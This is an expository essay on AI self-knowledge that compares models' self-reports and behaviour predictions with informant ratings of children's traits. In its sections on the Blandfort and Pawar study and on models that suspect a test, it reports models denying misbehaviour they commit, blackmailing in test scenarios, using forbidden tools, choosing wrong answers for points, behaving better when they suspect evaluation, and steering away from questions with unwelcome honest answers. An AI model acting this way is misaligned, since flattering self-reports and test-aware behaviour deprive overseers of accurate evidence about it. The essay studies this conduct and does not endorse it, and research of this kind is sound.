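Noisy measurement can't explain the low correlations. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation that random error in the measured rates would allow, leaving out cases where the reliability of those rates was below 0.5. Even with the exact test questions, the correlation was typically only 27% of that maximum. The models' answers were also consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95.

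A model that knows itself well could also predict its behaviour poorly if the question is vague, because it might imagine different situations from those in the test. Showing it the exact questions removes this problem, except in the four evaluations where the model works through a long task. In those, it saw only the opening of the task, so it may predict poorly just because long interactions are hard to forecast.

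If models had useful self-knowledge, they should predict their own behaviour better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They did slightly worse when asked about themselves (0.24 against 0.28), though the difference is within the margin of error. But a model might answer the general question by predicting its own response. In a preliminary analysis of the exam questions, models' predictions about another named model matched their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). The comparison with the general question therefore can't rule out self-knowledge by itself.

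Other models' answers are a stronger control, because those models have no access to the workings of the one being predicted. However, the figure of 0.35 exaggerates their advantage, because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which reduces random error. If ten models' answers each correlate with a model's behaviour at 0.25 and with each other at 0.50, their average will correlate with the behaviour at about 0.34.

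A fairer test is to compare how well models' answers match their own behaviour with how well they match other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively. We would expect a difference as small as 0.02 if nearly everything in the answers described AI assistants in general.

Models do differ enough for self-knowledge to be possible. If c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows, and r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, the share of reliable variation that is particular to the model is roughly

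1 − (r / c)²

If r is 0.60 and c is 0.90, for example, the share particular to each model is 56%. Models find the same exam subjects hard, so Blandfort and Pawar put this share at only about 4% for exam accuracy, compared with up to about 97% for the airline tasks. Failing to find self-knowledge on the exam questions is therefore weak evidence that models lack it, because there was hardly anything particular to each model to know.

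Another objection, suggested by Cronbach's calculation, is that a model's answer about itself could contain some self-knowledge and still predict its behaviour worse than a general answer would, if the rest of what it adds is noise. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model rated itself above AI agents in general in the conditions where it did exceed other models. The correlations in four versions of this test were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none differed reliably from zero.

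One result is more favourable to self-knowledge. Models' predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with their own behaviour (plausible range 0.05 to 0.20) after adjustment for the other models' average behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of discrimination and of giving way to users. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models could have based their predictions on something in the questions that affects assistants generally but that this group's average behaviour didn't capture.

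### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself did change how high its predicted rates were. In the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. People also tend to overrate themselves on valued qualities.

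The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. When asked what it would do, a model often seems to state a rule that it would not do such a thing, whereas a question about AI agents prompts it to estimate how often they do it. In one comparison, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents.

Describing the bad behaviour more explicitly made some models deny it more. A small Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%.

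Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, reduces their tendency to understate harm but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 27 points for questions about AI agents and 25 for questions about the model itself. When the behaviour was choosing wrong answers for points, models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents were 31 points too high.

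Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of levels after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. Even so, a model's claim that it would never use a forbidden tool shouldn't reassure a developer, because every model in the study gave that answer in every condition, including models that did use one.

### Larger models

The leading models' self-reports were more accurate than the smaller models' by only 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.17. The comparison covered four evaluations, because some leading models hardly ever misbehaved in the others, which left no variation to predict. An improvement of 0.17 would be large next to the average correlation of 0.04, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of scale on self-knowledge.

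Across the 12 entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to have more accurate self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance. When the leading models saw the exact questions, their predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Turning on reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general. Any gains in accuracy therefore seem to come from better general predictions about assistants.

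### Training a model on its own record

Developers might try to teach self-knowledge to models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often they had answered yes to various kinds of question. All four then predicted their own answering habits better. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved most, from a correlation of −0.17 to 0.72.

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 questions in 100, and training teaches it to report this rate. If the same training makes it answer yes to 80, its report is 20 percentage points too low, even though it learned what the developer taught it. Another round of training on the new rate could change the behaviour again, so the report becomes reliable only if the behaviour eventually stops changing.

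Llama 3.3 70B's answering habits changed most. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing how it behaved before training. Their published correlations are hard to reconcile with this, since they appear to show that its answers matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). For this model, at least, the practical downside of the change is unclear.

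The training also did little for other kinds of behaviour. Self-reports about discrimination improved in all four models, and for Gemma the correlation with actual behaviour rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical, so only the remaining 0.29 could reflect new self-knowledge. Self-reports about exam accuracy and giving way to users did not improve consistently.

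### Predicting a single reply

Other research has found that models can predict their own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a property of their own reply to a prompt, such as its second word, without writing the reply. They also trained a different model to make the same predictions, using the same record of the first model's replies. If that record were the only source of information, the two models should do equally well. The model predicting itself was right 48.5% of the time and the other model 31.8%. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its internal state that outsiders don't have.

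This is compatible with a self-advantage of only 0.02 because the studies involve different predictions. Predicting the second word of a reply requires a model to anticipate one computation it is about to perform, whereas saying how often it gives way to users on legal questions requires information about the outcomes of many computations that aren't taking place. A person may similarly know what they are about to say without knowing how often they interrupt people. In Binder and colleagues' results, the advantage disappeared when models predicted whether they would be sycophantic (74.5% for the model itself and 76.5% for the other).

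Blandfort and Pawar gave four models similar training on single replies and compared the two abilities directly:

| Model | Correct predictions about single replies, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

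They hypothesize that information about the next reply is already present in the model's activity, so training only has to teach the model to report it, whereas a rate over many situations isn't present in any single computation. They did not examine the models' internal activity.

The evidence that models have privileged access to their own single replies is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and found that each predicted the other just as well after the same training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

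A model could also have an advantage in such tests without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones. Since a model is most similar to itself, it should have an advantage in predicting itself even if it only works out what a model of its kind would say.

### Limits of the nine evaluations

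The evaluations were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. That should make it easier for the models to predict their own behaviour, which strengthens the negative result. The choice of models matters more, because "particular to this model" means different from the other models in the study. A tendency shared by Claude models but rare elsewhere would look more distinctive in a study with one Claude model than in one with six.

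Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail scenarios, and the researchers can't tell whether they would act the same way outside a test. A model that predicted zero misbehaviour in these scenarios was right about the test, but this didn't count in the study's measure of accuracy, a correlation, which requires some variation in behaviour. Models that misbehaved in up to 85% of runs of some scenarios also predicted rates close to zero, so the correct prediction wouldn't have distinguished the well-behaved model from them.

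The correlations also ignore a model's overall level. A model that correctly reported giving way to users more than most assistants do, but could not report in which subjects, would score zero. Cronbach counted accuracy about a person's overall level as a separate component. Blandfort and Pawar report that models' self-reports were too low by nearly the same amount as the average of other models' self-reports. But these two figures will be nearly equal when averaged over a whole group, however accurate each model's self-report is. Whether models can accurately report their own overall levels therefore remains largely untested.

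### Earlier positive results under the same controls

Some matches between self-report and behaviour could come entirely from what models have in common. In Huang and colleagues' study of values, every pair of models made almost identical choices, so one model's stated values could have predicted another model's choices about as well as they predicted its own. The close match between preferences and donation advice in Slama and colleagues' study would show self-knowledge only if a model's own preferences predicted its advice better than another model's preferences did.

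The link that Kocielnik and colleagues found between self-report and honesty needs a similar check. If the two versions of the questionnaire push every model's answers and behaviour in the same direction, Claude's answers would predict Llama's behaviour. Persona studies have a simpler problem, because anyone who reads the instruction to be extremely anxious can predict anxious posts.

Contreras's results already include one of these controls because they compare 25 models with one another. A description that fits every assistant equally well can't produce a correlation across models. If the correlation of 0.40 for verbosity is real, it reflects distinctive accuracy, but its margin of error includes zero.

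Fine-tuned models provide the best evidence that a self-description can be about a particular model. Plunkett and colleagues trained random weights into their models, and the models reported those weights accurately. A general picture of AI assistants would not have given them this information. It also would not lead a model to call itself harmful, as Vaugrante and colleagues' models did after training on insecure code. But some models in that study underrated their harm after an incomplete repair, perhaps because their self-descriptions had returned to those of an ordinary assistant before their behaviour did.

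## Which source reflects the trait

A mother can accurately describe how her son behaves at home, and a model trained to take risks can report that it takes them. Whether either report reflects a trait depends on the definition of "trait", and psychologists use several.

### What "trait" can mean

The word "trait" often means a hidden cause that affects every report on a person. *What Personality Scales Measure* describes two forms of this view. In the classical form, a score is the trait plus random error. The newer form adds systematic bias from the respondent's theory of personality, such as a teacher's assumption that untidy children are also disobedient.

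If one hidden cause explains all the agreement between informants, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their own correlations with that cause. The average correlations in the 1987 meta-analysis were 0.27 for parents and teachers, 0.25 for parents and children, and 0.20 for teachers and children. The cause would therefore correlate at 0.58 with parents' ratings, 0.46 with teachers' and 0.43 with children's. If that cause is the trait, parents would be the best single source, but even the best weighted combination of all three would correlate with the trait at only about 0.71.

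But nearly any three positive correlations would fit such a model, so the calculation doesn't show that a single cause exists. Parents could also rank highest because they share something with each of the other informants. They live with the child and, like the teacher, they are adults judging the child from outside.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that a person's pattern of reactions, such as doing X when one thing happens and Y when another does, is part of their personality. Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did when another child teased them or was friendly, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time out. The researchers compared each child with the camp average for each situation.

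One child was far more verbally aggressive than others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendliness and not particularly aggressive after a warning. A single total could make these two children look alike. To test whether such patterns last, the researchers correlated each child's profile on one set of occasions with that child's profile on another. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. These figures would be close to zero if departures from the average were only noise, so the patterns are real, though weak for some kinds of behaviour.

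Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly use "trait" more narrowly in a 2016 model, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves*. They define the trait as what a person and those who know them agree on about that person. Identity is the part of the person's self-view that others don't share, and reputation is the part of others' view that the person doesn't share.

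In the simplest version of this model, the correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings gives the trait's share of the variation. Other people's ratings share both trait and reputation, so any extra agreement among them is due to reputation. In the 1987 averages, parents' ratings correlated with children's self-ratings at 0.25, and ratings by informants in the same role, such as two parents, correlated at 0.60. The trait would make up 25% of the variation in a parent's ratings, and reputation another 35%. But that 35% would include anything the child does at home and doesn't report, so a reputation in this sense can be accurate.

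### Trusting behaviour

The argument for relying on observed behaviour assumes that a trait such as aggressiveness is a tendency to act in certain ways. Ratings summarise acts that people have seen or remember, and can be mistaken. On this view, researchers should trust a large enough record of acts over any rating.

However, an observer can't tell from an act alone why someone did it. A child may sit quietly because she is content or because she is afraid. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, raise the same problem for models playing games in which they can cooperate or act in their own interest. A model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has misjudged what the other player will do.

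One defence of behavioural evidence is that more varied situations can separate these explanations. A model that cooperates only to earn favours should stop in the last round, when no favour can follow. Abels and colleagues had models play three games under 24 different persona instructions. They used the choices in each game to estimate what the model seemed to value and how imperfectly it pursued this. The estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, whereas 15 standard tests of preferences, given outside the games, did not consistently predict play. Behaviour can therefore reveal something more general than a single act, although the differences here came from persona instructions. Varying the situation helps less with feelings, because a frightened child may sit quietly everywhere.

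Researchers also learn more from choices that have consequences than from hypothetical ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A model with this tendency could still answer every question truthfully, because the tendency affects which questions it chooses to answer.

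### Trusting what the sources share

Every source has faults, but the faults in a mother's report may differ from those in a teacher's. If they do, whatever the two reports share probably comes from the child, and it is the best estimate of the trait.

One objection to averaging informants' ratings is that informants can share a fault, as when both parents view their son too negatively. Another is that the differences between informants can be real. For each of 31 people, Albright, Kenny and colleagues collected ratings from three family members, three friends and three co-workers. Informants in the same group agreed about the person's personality, but agreement was weaker between groups, whose members did not know each other. An average of all nine ratings would hide what the co-workers agreed on but the family had never seen.

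De Los Reyes and colleagues compare researchers who use several informants to journalists who look for sources on every side of a story. A journalist who printed only what every source confirmed would leave out much of the story.

Someone who wants to know how a child behaves in general can accept both objections. If the informants come from different settings, as the satellite model requires, what their reports share is a reasonable estimate of the child's general tendency. The rest may still describe how the child behaves at home or at school, so it would be a mistake to call all of it error.

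### Trusting the person about inner states

Some traits consist largely of feelings, which only the person who has them can access directly. For these traits, a sincere self-report should outweigh other people's guesses. Vazire takes this view of self-esteem in her essay for the National Humanities Center. Someone who feels extremely proud of who they are has high self-esteem, even if their friends think otherwise.

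Eric Schwitzgebel, one of several philosophers who replied to the essay, pointed out that anxiety, as a trait, is comparative. A girl may know that speaking in class frightens her without knowing that it frightens most of her classmates too. He also noted that the participants in Vazire's study rated themselves before giving the stressful speech. Those who had called themselves anxious may have made less effort to hide their anxiety, which would make their self-ratings look more accurate than they were.

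A questionnaire partly solves the problem of comparison, because the girl only has to report how often she feels sick before school, and the psychologist can compare her answer with other girls' answers.

Valerie Tiberius and Anna Alexandrova gave the harder example of insecurity, an inner state that an insecure person may not admit even to themselves. Vazire agreed. She expects people to judge themselves poorly on traits that are both inward and strongly good or bad, and thinks someone very close to them is probably the best judge. Self-reports are therefore most trustworthy for feelings that carry little pride or shame.

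### Trusting whoever predicts the outcome

Psychologists usually collect ratings to make a decision, such as whether a child needs help, and that decision depends on what is likely to happen to the child. On this argument, the informant whose ratings best predict the outcome deserves the most weight, and the best informant may differ between outcomes.

Verhulst, Koot and Van der Ende (1994), in *Differential Predictive Value of Parents' and Teachers' Reports of Children's Problem Behaviors*, tested this with 946 Dutch children from the general population, aged 4 to 11 at the start. Parents and teachers completed the Child Behavior Checklist forms. Six years later, interviewers asked the parents about six signs of trouble in the previous two years: learning problems, behaviour problems at school, use of mental health services, an unmet need for help, suicidal behaviour and trouble with the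 police. The researchers counted a total problem score as high if it was above the 85th percentile. These are the percentages of children who later had at least one sign of trouble:

| Who had given the child a high score | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 7% |
| Parent only | 25% | 14% |
| Teacher only | 27% | 19% |
| Both | 36% | 56% |

A high score from the teacher multiplied the odds of trouble by 3.5, and one from the parent by 2.9. The difference is well within the margin of error. The parents also supplied the outcomes, which should have favoured their own earlier ratings, yet the teachers' ratings did at least as well.

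Going by the percentages, about 132 children had some sign of trouble. Both informants had given high scores to about 22 of them, one informant to about 42, and neither to about 68. A psychologist who acted only when both informants reported many problems would have missed the 42. Children with a high score from only one informant had about twice the risk of trouble, which means that much of the disagreement between parents and teachers can't be random error.

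In a more recent study, children's own ratings predicted depression better than their parents' ratings did. Zhong and colleagues followed 442 American girls for six years, during which 173 developed a depressive disorder. Each standard deviation of self-rated neuroticism multiplied the odds of depression by 2.03, compared with 1.51 for the parent's rating. After adjustment for the girl's own rating, the parent's rating no longer clearly predicted depression. However, the diagnoses came from interviews with the girls, which gives self-ratings an advantage because a girl who readily reports distress would both rate herself as more neurotic and describe more symptoms.

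Outcomes that neither informant reports make a fairer test. In *Psychiatric symptoms at age 8 as predictors of specialized health service use*, a study of a large Finnish sample, parents' reports of conduct problems were strongly associated with using psychiatric services in adulthood, especially for males. *The contribution of parent and youth information to identify mental health disorders* cites research in which adolescents' own reports predicted later criminal behaviour in community samples. It also notes that adolescents in clinics may under-report behavioural problems, so the best informant may depend on the sample as well as the outcome.

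Reputation can predict success in adults. In *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance*, Connelly and colleagues studied 422 cadets in South Korea to find out why observers' ratings predict job performance better than self-ratings do. The main finding is the title of the university's press release, *Reputation is key to predicting performance* (Medical Xpress, 2021). If superiors judge performance, though, reputation may predict it partly because both consist of other people's opinions.

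With children, too, a rating can predict an outcome even when it is wrong. A teacher who wrongly thinks a boy is aggressive may refer him to a psychologist, and her rating will then predict his use of services. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing outcomes that the informant neither reports nor influences. Even then, a rating that predicts well contains useful information but may not measure the trait named on the form, just as poverty may predict trouble with the police but isn't a trait of the child. Prediction is therefore more helpful for choosing which source to use than for deciding which one reflects the trait.

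### A child who is aggressive only at school

Suppose a boy hits a classmate about once a week and never hits anyone at home. His teacher reports the hitting, his mother reports none, and observers at school and at home would confirm both reports. Averaging the two would rate him as moderately aggressive, which does not describe him in either place. His own report of how often he hits is no more authoritative than theirs, though he may know what provokes him.

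The Dutch study suggests that the teacher's report helps predict later trouble even if the mother disagrees. For externalising problems, about 22% of the children with a high score only from the teacher later had some sign of trouble, compared with about 10% of those with low scores from both and 47% of those with high scores from both.

Aggression at school could also be a lasting tendency. Verhulst and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers' ratings of children's total problems correlated at 0.37 with teachers' ratings of the same children four years later. By then a child usually has a different teacher, so one teacher's bias can't explain the correlation. It is also higher than the 0.29 that Rescorla and colleagues found between parents' and teachers' total scores at the same time. Teachers may pass their opinions on to one another, but the correlation over four years suggests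 that part of how children behave at school persists.

An if-then pattern describes this boy best. His mother and teacher each report one half of it accurately, and neither has a reason to change their rating.

### A child whose anxiety nobody sees

A thirteen-year-old girl might lie awake worrying but talk in class and joke at dinner. Her parents, her teacher and observers would all see little sign of anxiety. Under McAbee and Connelly's model, nearly all of her self-rating would count as identity, because nobody shares her view. But she does feel anxious, so a definition of the trait that requires other people to notice it would miss her problem.

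When informants disagree about a young person's emotional symptoms, the young person's own report should decide unless there is good reason to doubt it. In *Clinician-rated mental health in outpatient child and adolescent mental health services*, young people's reports were the best predictor of clinicians' ratings of emotional symptoms, and parents' and teachers' reports added nothing. But teachers' reports added considerably to the prediction of attention problems and problems with other children. The clinicians may have relied on what the young people told them, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a later outcome would be.

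Parents may also become less aware of such problems over time. *Continuity of Psychopathology Throughout Adolescence and Young Adulthood* found that problems, especially internalising ones, were less continuous in parents' reports than in young people's own. But the two analyses covered different periods, which could explain some of the difference.

Observed behaviour can still correct details of the girl's account. If she reports sleeping three hours a night and a sleep recorder shows eight, the recorder's figure is correct, but it can't show that she isn't worried.

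### A model that has learned to call itself careful

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of answers in which it describes itself as careful, but on no examples of careful work. The model then rates its carefulness 5 out of 5 every time.

In the experiments on risky choices, researchers trained a model to make such choices, and it then described itself as risk-seeking. Here, by contrast, training changed the self-description directly, so the model might give the same answer even if its work were careless. A self-report is evidence of a trait only if whatever produces the behaviour also affects the report.

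Carefulness is mainly a matter of what someone does, such as checking a calculation or asking before deleting a file, so the argument for trusting people about their inner states doesn't support the model's description of itself as careful. Carefulness is also a desirable quality, and even people are unreliable judges of their own desirable qualities. Agreement with an LLM judge adds little evidence if the judge and the model have learned the same idea of a good assistant. Training on the self-description might have made the model's work more careful too, but the developer has to examine that work to find out.

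### Comparing children with models

Researchers report correlations for both children and models, but similar-looking figures can measure different things:

| Sources compared | Correlation | Calculated across | What the sources had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and teacher | 0.27 | Children | Different settings |
| Two informants in the same role | 0.60 | Children | Largely the same setting |
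| People and LLM judges | 0.51 | 25 models | Replies from the same set |
| Model's self-report and people | 0.09 | 25 models | People saw replies; the model saw only the questionnaire |
| Model's prediction and its own behaviour | 0.24 | Conditions within each model | The model saw the exact test questions |

The figures 0.27 and 0.09 both depend on how much the individuals differ, and 25 assistants with similar training may differ less than a few hundred children do. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models know themselves a third as well as parents and teachers know children.

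The last row has no counterpart in the studies of parents and teachers, which compare children with one another. The camp data come closer, because they show in which situations each child departed from the average. To match the test given to models, researchers would have to ask each child to predict those situations. Mischel and Shoda report a related result for 63 college students whom researchers had observed for signs of conscientiousness. The stability of the if-then profiles was nearly 0.5 among students who considered themselves consistent and close to zero among those who considered themselves inconsistent. People may therefore know something about how stable their patterns are, but the students didn't have to describe them.

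The agreement of 0.51 between people and LLM judges isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 between parents and teachers, because the people and judges rated written replies to the same 20 messages. A fairer comparison would be with two people who watch recordings of the same child. The equivalent of a parent and a teacher would be two people who use one model for different purposes, such as writing software and getting personal advice. Both could be right even if they disagreed about how cautious the model was.

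Because a model often produces both its self-report and its behaviour as text, the two can match for reasons unrelated to any trait. In the card game, for example, a model with a habit of writing high numbers would report a high appetite for risk and also turn over many cards. But the shared format doesn't guarantee a match. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues pushed self-reports and choices in opposite directions by changing the models' internal activity.

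Children and models also differ in what they can remember. A boy who hit someone yesterday can usually remember it when he fills in the form. A model in a new conversation normally has no record of earlier ones, so it can describe its habits accurately only if training has given it that information. When a boy's report doesn't match his behaviour, he may have forgotten, hidden something or understood the question differently, while a model may never have had the information.

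### Models that suspect a test

Observation is a good standard only if the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that suspects it is being tested may follow rules that it would otherwise break. For example, two leading models never misbehaved in Blandfort and Pawar's blackmail scenarios, but that doesn't show how they would act if they believed the situation was real.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its overall rate of rule-breaking could be much lower than its rate when it suspects nothing. Suppose it breaks the rules in 3% of all test runs, but never in runs where it suspects a test. Its rate in the other runs is 6% if it suspects a test half of the time, and 30% if it suspects one 90% of the time. The overall rate could also be higher than the rate when it suspects nothing, if the model breaks more rules when it concludes that nothing in the scenario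 is real.

Running the test more often doesn't solve this problem, because averaging over many runs reduces random error but not the effect of a suspicion that most runs provoke. Researchers could compare the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test with the rest, but it may suspect one without saying so. The two sets may also differ in other ways, because the least realistic scenarios probably provoke the suspicion.

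Hartshorne and May hid the purpose of their honesty tests from children, who might have behaved differently had they known it. A language model's training data may include descriptions of the kind of test it is given, so the purpose may be harder to hide. Records of ordinary use are a better check, provided that nothing in that use suggests to the model that it is being tested. Until test results agree with those records, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the model behaves with users.

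### Telling a broad trait from a narrow rule

A tendency can be real and lasting but too narrow to count as a broad trait. In Kocielnik, Han and colleagues' experiments, the models' word-sorting had a stability of 0.98 between the two arrangements. This shows that each model sorted words consistently, but not that it was prejudiced in everything it did.

Mischel and Shoda distinguish between a place or activity, such as a playground or an arithmetic test, and the feature of it that matters to the person, such as being criticised. The distinction suggests a test for the boy who hits classmates. If being at school triggers the hitting, he should hit people there even when nobody provokes him, and not at his football club. If teasing triggers it, he should hit people who tease him in either place and leave others alone. The second pattern would predict his behaviour in places where nobody has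 yet observed him.

Researchers can test a model in the same way. Suppose a developer has trained one to double-check doses in medical questions. Researchers could give it a non-medical task that still needs care, such as converting units in an engineer's spreadsheet, and a medical task that doesn't, such as writing a short poem about aspirin. A broadly careful model would check the spreadsheet and write the poem without checking for doses. A model with a narrow rule might check for doses in the poem and miss errors in the spreadsheet.

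The new situations must also give the model a reason to skip checking its work, such as an impatient user or a reward for finishing quickly, because nearly any model may check when the instructions ask for it and there is plenty of time. The model's choices in these situations would be more informative than asking it again whether it is careful.

Some results pass part of this test. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a short and a long version of several tasks. The models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The preference held across three kinds of tedious task and many lengths, so a rule about alphabetical lists can't explain it. But all the tasks were short text exercises, so the result doesn't show that a model would cut corners in a tedious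 week of software work.

Correlations between tests can measure how broad a trait is. If models that check spreadsheets also tend to check medical doses and travel bookings, the three tests have something in common, and their total measures carefulness better than any one of them does. If the three results are unrelated across models, each test measures only a separate habit, even if the models repeat that habit consistently.
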